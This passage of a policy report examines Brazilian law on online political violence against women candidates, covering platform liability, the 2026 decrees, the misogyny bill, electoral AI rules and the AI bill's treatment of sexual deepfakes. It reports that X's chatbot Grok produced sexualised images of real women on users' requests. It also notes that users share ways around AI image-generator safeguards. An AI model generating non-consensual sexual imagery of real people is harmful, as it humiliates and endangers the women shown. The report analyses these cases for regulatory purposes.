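- For paid promotion and networks of bots, the court presumes that the platform is liable.
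- For the mass circulation of certain serious content, platforms have a duty of care and are liable for systemic failure. The list includes crimes against women because they are women, content that spreads hatred of women, and transphobic incitement.

On 17 June 2026, the court settled requests for clarification and unanimously approved a consolidated text that applies until Congress passes a law, Coutinho reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* (2026), the overall structure did not change, but the text now expressly makes a platform that has received a notice jointly liable with the person who wrote the unlawful post. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026) adds that the court rejected strict liability (liability without fault) and gave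 companies 60 days to set up the systems that the duty of care requires.

The ruling resembles MonitorA's test in some ways. If someone falsely calls a candidate a thief, she has at most a complaint about her honour, so she may still need a court order. "Puta comunista" is harder to classify because a company could treat it as an offence against one woman's honour or as hatred of women, and the two have different legal consequences. Critics of the ruling can fairly say that deleting such posts is safer for the company.

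Mass insults remain a problem under the new rules. The duty of care covers seriously unlawful content that circulates widely, and ordinary insults do not become seriously unlawful even when there are thousands of them.

### The decrees and the misogyny bill

The Presidência da República issued two decrees on 20 May 2026. *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) amends the regulations under the Marco Civil to set out platforms' duties. *Decreto 12976* (2026) deals with violence against women online and took effect on 20 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirement in Decree No. 12,976 of 2026* (2026).

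The decree on women partly matches what the MonitorA researchers had asked for. It recognises that discrimination on several grounds makes violence against women worse, which is close to their view that gender, race and other markers act together. But it defines this violence as acts against women because of their "female sex". In both the 2022 and 2024 reports, the researchers asked lawmakers to replace "sex" with "gender" in the 2021 law on political violence, because the narrower word could exclude trans women. The decree's wording raises the same doubt, although the court's ruling covers transphobic incitement separately.

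ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, has opened a channel for complaints that platforms are breaking the decrees. Macia (2026) reported this in *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos* on 5 October, the day after the first round of the general election. The agency will normally examine complaints together and look at individual cases only exceptionally. This suits abuse made up of many small acts, since a pattern across complaints may reveal a failure that no single post would show, but it offers little to a candidate who needs one post removed before voting day. The channel also does not give researchers the data they would need to check the companies' work, which was central to the outside oversight Martins wanted.

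The decrees may be changed or struck down. In *Por que os novos decretos sobre redes sociais são alvo de ações*, Ramalho (2026) reported in July that opponents had challenged them in the Supreme Court, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes was handling the cases. The dispute concerns the risk of censorship and the effect on technology start-ups.

Congress, meanwhile, has focused on criminal law. PL 896/2023 would add misogyny to the crimes of prejudice, alongside racism. Senado Notícias' *Câmara deve votar projeto que inclui misoginia entre os crimes de preconceito* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it in March 2026 and that the Chamber was treating it as urgent. A version presented to a Chamber working group added the suspension of online profiles and heavier penalties for people who commit the crime to gain engagement, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Criminalização da misoginia* (2026).

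The Senate approved the bill unanimously, but Bolsonaro's allies and the Christian caucus strongly opposed it in the Chamber, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara acelera projeto que criminaliza a misoginia apesar de resistência da bancada* (2026). Câmara dos Deputados' *Grupo de trabalho aprova relatório final sobre criminalização da misoginia* (2026) reports that the working group had approved a final text and expected a vote by early July. On 13 July the vote still had no date, according to Brasil de Fato's *Sob pressão de movimentos feministas e sem data para votação* (2026).

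The bill would make misogyny a crime, which Martins argued in 2022 would not solve the problem. Araújo, Branco and colleagues took a similar view in the report she supervised. They did not call for repealing existing crimes, but wanted lawmakers to add civil, administrative and educational measures, such as fines and the rapid removal of abusive campaign advertising. They also wanted the 2021 law to cover aspiring candidates and political aides and to include protective measures. The 2022 report had suggested modelling these measures on Brazil's domestic violence law, under which a judge can forbid an aggressor to approach or contact the victim. Such an order could help a candidate during a campaign, long before a criminal trial ended.

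## Deepfakes of women candidates and Brazil's AI bill

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. MonitorA searches comments for offensive words, so it would miss a fake nude of a candidate. Araújo, Branco and colleagues list "deepnudes" among the abuses of the 2024 municipal elections, but took their two examples from the press.

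The first example is Tabata Amaral in São Paulo. The source is a fact-check by Projeto Comprova from 13 September 2024, whose headline describes a disinformation campaign comparing Amaral to a creator of adult content and does not mention AI. People can run such a campaign without AI, for example by putting a candidate's name on another woman's photographs, so the case is better evidence of sexual disinformation than of deepfakes. The second example is clearer, because the newspaper O Globo reported on 7 September that a council candidate in Rio de Janeiro said someone had used AI to make a pornographic montage of her.

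### What Martins has written on the subject

Martins does not appear to have commented publicly on PL 2338/2023, the AI bill. Her closest known work is a guide to gendered disinformation that she co-wrote for InternetLab and the Supreme Court's programme against disinformation. In *Desinformação*, Cintra, Vilela and colleagues (2025) argue that making and sharing intimate images of women is gender violence when people use them to humiliate women and reassert power over them.

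The guide treats deepfakes as a new form of an old abuse. Brazilians were already sharing intimate images of women without consent in the early 2000s, and some of those images were montages made on a computer. AI has made the fakes more realistic. Sexual accusations can also work without an image, as in one of the guide's examples, where attackers falsely claim that a journalist traded sexual favours for information.

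Court filings from 2024 fit this account. Ana Claudia Santano, who studied them for MonitorA, found that attacks on women's honour were almost all about whether they were "respectable", often with claims about their sexual behaviour. A law aimed only at AI would not address most of that abuse.

### The electoral court's rules

In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, adopted rules on AI in campaigns through Resolution 23.732. Campaigns that use AI to create or alter images or sound must label the result clearly, with exceptions for routine editing. The resolution bans deepfakes meant to help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat.

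Platforms must take steps to limit the spread of false electoral content. During the campaign, they also share liability if they fail to immediately remove certain material, including AI content that breaks the labelling rules.

These rules work better against a fake speech by a rival than against a fake nude. The specific ban on deepfakes covers audio, video and combinations of the two, but a fake nude may be a still picture. A still picture would have to come under a broader ban on fabricated content that spreads falsehoods and could damage the fairness or integrity of the election. That risk to the election may be hard to show when a council candidate's image circulated in only a few chat groups, however much it hurt her. The penalty of losing a seat also would not deter an anonymous user who is not a candidate.

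The court imposed further demands for the October 2026 general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes them as immediate and severe for companies, which had to meet them without a general AI law.

Criminal law covers some of the gap. Since 2018 the Penal Code has made it a crime to edit a person into a nude or sexual scene. Psychological violence against a woman carries a basic penalty of six months to two years in prison, and Law 15.123/2025, in force since April 2025, raises the penalty by half when the offender uses AI. Both laws punish the person who makes or uses the image, but neither requires companies to stop their software from producing it.

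### How common are they?

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey by Security Hero, an online-security company. According to the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, the report of a federal working group, the survey counted 3,725 pornographic deepfake videos online in 2022 and 21,019 in 2023, an increase of 464%. Such videos made up 98% of all deepfake videos, and 99% of the people they targeted were women. These worldwide figures from three years ago are good evidence that sexual deepfakes target women, but they don't measure how often people make such deepfakes of Brazilian candidates.

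Santano's 82 court cases do not settle the question either, because she sorted them by legal provision and type of violence, with no category for manipulated images. Her data therefore can't be used to tell how many of the 31 cases with an online element involved a deepfake. One of her four interviewees called deepfakes and montages a recurring strategy against women candidates. Sealed cases are missing from her count, and some of them may well be about intimate images.

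Other Brazilian sources describe the problem without measuring it. *Deepfakes, Democracia e violência política de gênero* (Dias and Pigatto, 2026) discusses elections in São Paulo, drawing mainly on existing literature. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026) compiled cases of gender violence involving AI, including a headline reporting that deepfakes had affected more than 30 women in the interior of São Paulo state in two years. The headline does not identify the women as candidates.

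There is too little evidence to call sexual deepfakes common in Brazilian campaigns, but they still deserve attention because a single image can damage a candidate and the images have become much easier to make. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users replied to photos of women by asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to show the women in bikinis, often in sexual poses. This became a viral trend, according to the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais. On 20 January 2026, the data protection agency ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat recommended that X prevent the creation and spread of such images.

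Clarice Tavares, now InternetLab's research director, told Global Voices' *Brazil* (2026) that Grok drew attention because the tool that made the images was part of the social network that spread them. She considered the problem systemic and not confined to one platform. The case also raises separate legal questions about what duties a company may have for what its AI produces and for how it distributes the result.

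### What the AI bill would do

PL 2338/2023 would place duties on the companies that build, supply and use AI systems. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 has five main parts:

1. Before launching a system, a company can assess how risky it is. This preliminary assessment is generally treated as good practice, but it is compulsory for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and for general-purpose systems.
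2. Systems that pose an "excessive risk" are illegal. They include systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to cause harm, social scoring by the state, and systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material.
3. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavier duties. The list includes AI used to select workers or students, decide who gets public services, or assist in medical diagnosis. Companies must assess the effects of these systems on people's rights, test them, keep records and provide human supervision.
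4. People affected by AI have a right to know when they are interacting with it, and rights to privacy and non-discrimination. If a high-risk system affects them, they can also ask for an explanation, contest a decision and request human review.
5. ANPD would coordinate a national network of regulators. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and fines could reach 50 million reais per violation or 2% of a company's revenue.

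The bill also requires synthetic content to carry an identifier that shows where it came from.

Suppose that someone uses an app to make a fake nude of a candidate and posts it on a social network, whose ranking system then shows it to thousands of people. The Senate text would treat the app and the ranking system as follows:

| | App that makes fake nudes of adults | Platform's ranking system |
|---|---|---|
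| Banned as an excessive risk? | Not specifically | No |
| Listed as high-risk? | No | No, the Senate removed it |
| Compulsory preliminary assessment? | Yes, as generative AI | Not for ranking alone |
| Must mark synthetic content? | Yes | Not for ranking alone |

So the app's main specific duties would be to assess its risks and mark its images. A marker might help a candidate prove that an image is fake, and the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais considers the harm worse when nothing shows that AI made the image. But a fake nude can humiliate a woman even when everyone knows it is fake. The ban on child abuse material could still apply to an app that accepts photographs of anyone, because some users would upload pictures of girls.

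The platform would have fewer duties under this bill. An earlier Senate draft listed large-scale systems that recommend and distribute content as high-risk, which would have required a platform to examine in advance whether its ranking system was spreading abuse of women. Senators removed that entry shortly before the final vote. The main controls on the platform are therefore the TSE's rules and the duties the Supreme Court created in 2025, which barely affect a ranking system that promotes lawful insults.

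### Proposals to close the gap

The federal government's digital policy secretariat set up its working group on deepfakes in May 2025. Officials, academics and people from civil society met every two weeks and eventually focused on amendments to the AI bill. They concluded that the Senate text had no rules specifically for deepfakes.

In slides shown to the Chamber of Deputies in September 2025, the Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes proposed changes to several articles of the AI bill. The changes would give people a right to protection against the use of their image in deepfakes, and would strengthen the ban on child sexual abuse deepfakes and extend it to intimate images of anyone made without consent. The identifier on synthetic content would also include information about the person shown and whether they had consented. The group also wanted explicit protection for satire and parody, which matters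 for politicians because voters often mock them with altered images.

The group's 2026 report also discusses a less absolute approach, in which companies could let users generate nude or sexual deepfakes only if they identified those users and gave them a way to declare that the woman shown had consented.

A declaration is weak protection, because a person who wants to humiliate a candidate can lie. Identification is more useful, since it gives her someone to sue or report. But it would make companies keep records of people who create lawful sexual images, and a leak of those records would do great harm. Neither measure would stop someone from using software on their own computer to make deepfakes. Secretaria de Políticas Digitais notes that users on Reddit and Telegram already share ways around the safeguards in commercial AI systems.

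InternetLab took a firmer position in a technical note in April 2026, after Martins had left. According to Global Voices, it wanted nonconsensual sexual deepfakes classed as an excessive risk and therefore banned. It also wanted companies to build safety into their products from the start and schools to teach students how algorithms and AI tools work. The note also covers cases outside politics, from 2023 and 2024, in which teenagers in Rio de Janeiro and Bahia allegedly made fake nudes of classmates.

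The note also warns against relying mainly on criminal law, as Martins did in 2022. A ban on the tools fits that view because it puts the duty on companies before anyone is hurt. Its success would depend on how it defines the banned tools. A ban on apps that advertise "undressing" women would be fairly easy to apply, but it would be harder to decide when a general image generator becomes illegal because some users get past its filters.

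The similarity between the two sets of proposals is not independent confirmation that they would work, because the working group had ties to InternetLab. Its members included João Brant, a former member of InternetLab's general assembly, and Mariana Valente, whom the 2024 MonitorA report lists as an InternetLab collaborator. The group's report also cites an InternetLab submission by Tavares, Valente and Catharina Vilela.

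### Support, objections and delay

Digital-rights groups wanted more from the bill than rules on deepfakes. In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that AI reproduces existing social discrimination, and that companies should therefore be responsible for transparency and diversity from the design stage. This resembles Martins's approach to online violence.

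Later, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) proposed its own wording for the articles on risk. It was concerned, among other things, that large companies could avoid their duties by leaving risky products to small firms and then buying those firms. The coalition also described the list of excessive risks as open to additions but not removals. On that reading, sexual deepfakes could be added later even if Congress left them out now.

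The national industry confederation, Google and Meta resisted the AI bill in the Senate, Brasil de Fato reported. According to Congresso em Foco, businesses feared excessive regulation, and responsibility for content was also disputed. Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, responded by cutting costly requirements, creating a simplified regime to encourage innovation, and focusing governance duties on high-risk systems.

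The concern about cost is reasonable, since a small firm with a harmless product should not need the same paperwork as a company that screens job applicants. But the list of high-risk systems becomes far more important when the bill concentrates duties on them. Senators took ranking systems off that list, which freed the largest platforms from the bill's main duties for the part of their business that most affects women candidates.

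FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, saw a drawback to having no law, writing in its study of the bill that the lack of a specific framework creates legal uncertainty. Some supporters of strict rules blamed the government as well as industry for weakening the text. A commentary in Brasil de Fato accused the government of helping to dismantle the proposal in November 2024, days after President Lula had called for AI governance at the G20.

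The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments and an agreement between the parties, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). It then went to a special committee in the Chamber, which held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

Progress then slowed. In June 2026 Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted an agreement with the Senate before holding a vote. Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the senators, which gave him a practical reason to seek one. By mid-July deputies had put off the vote until after the elections,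 according to Startupi.

The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, three days before the first round, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). This was the second election since the Senate vote was first planned, and candidates therefore still had no general law covering the companies that make these tools.
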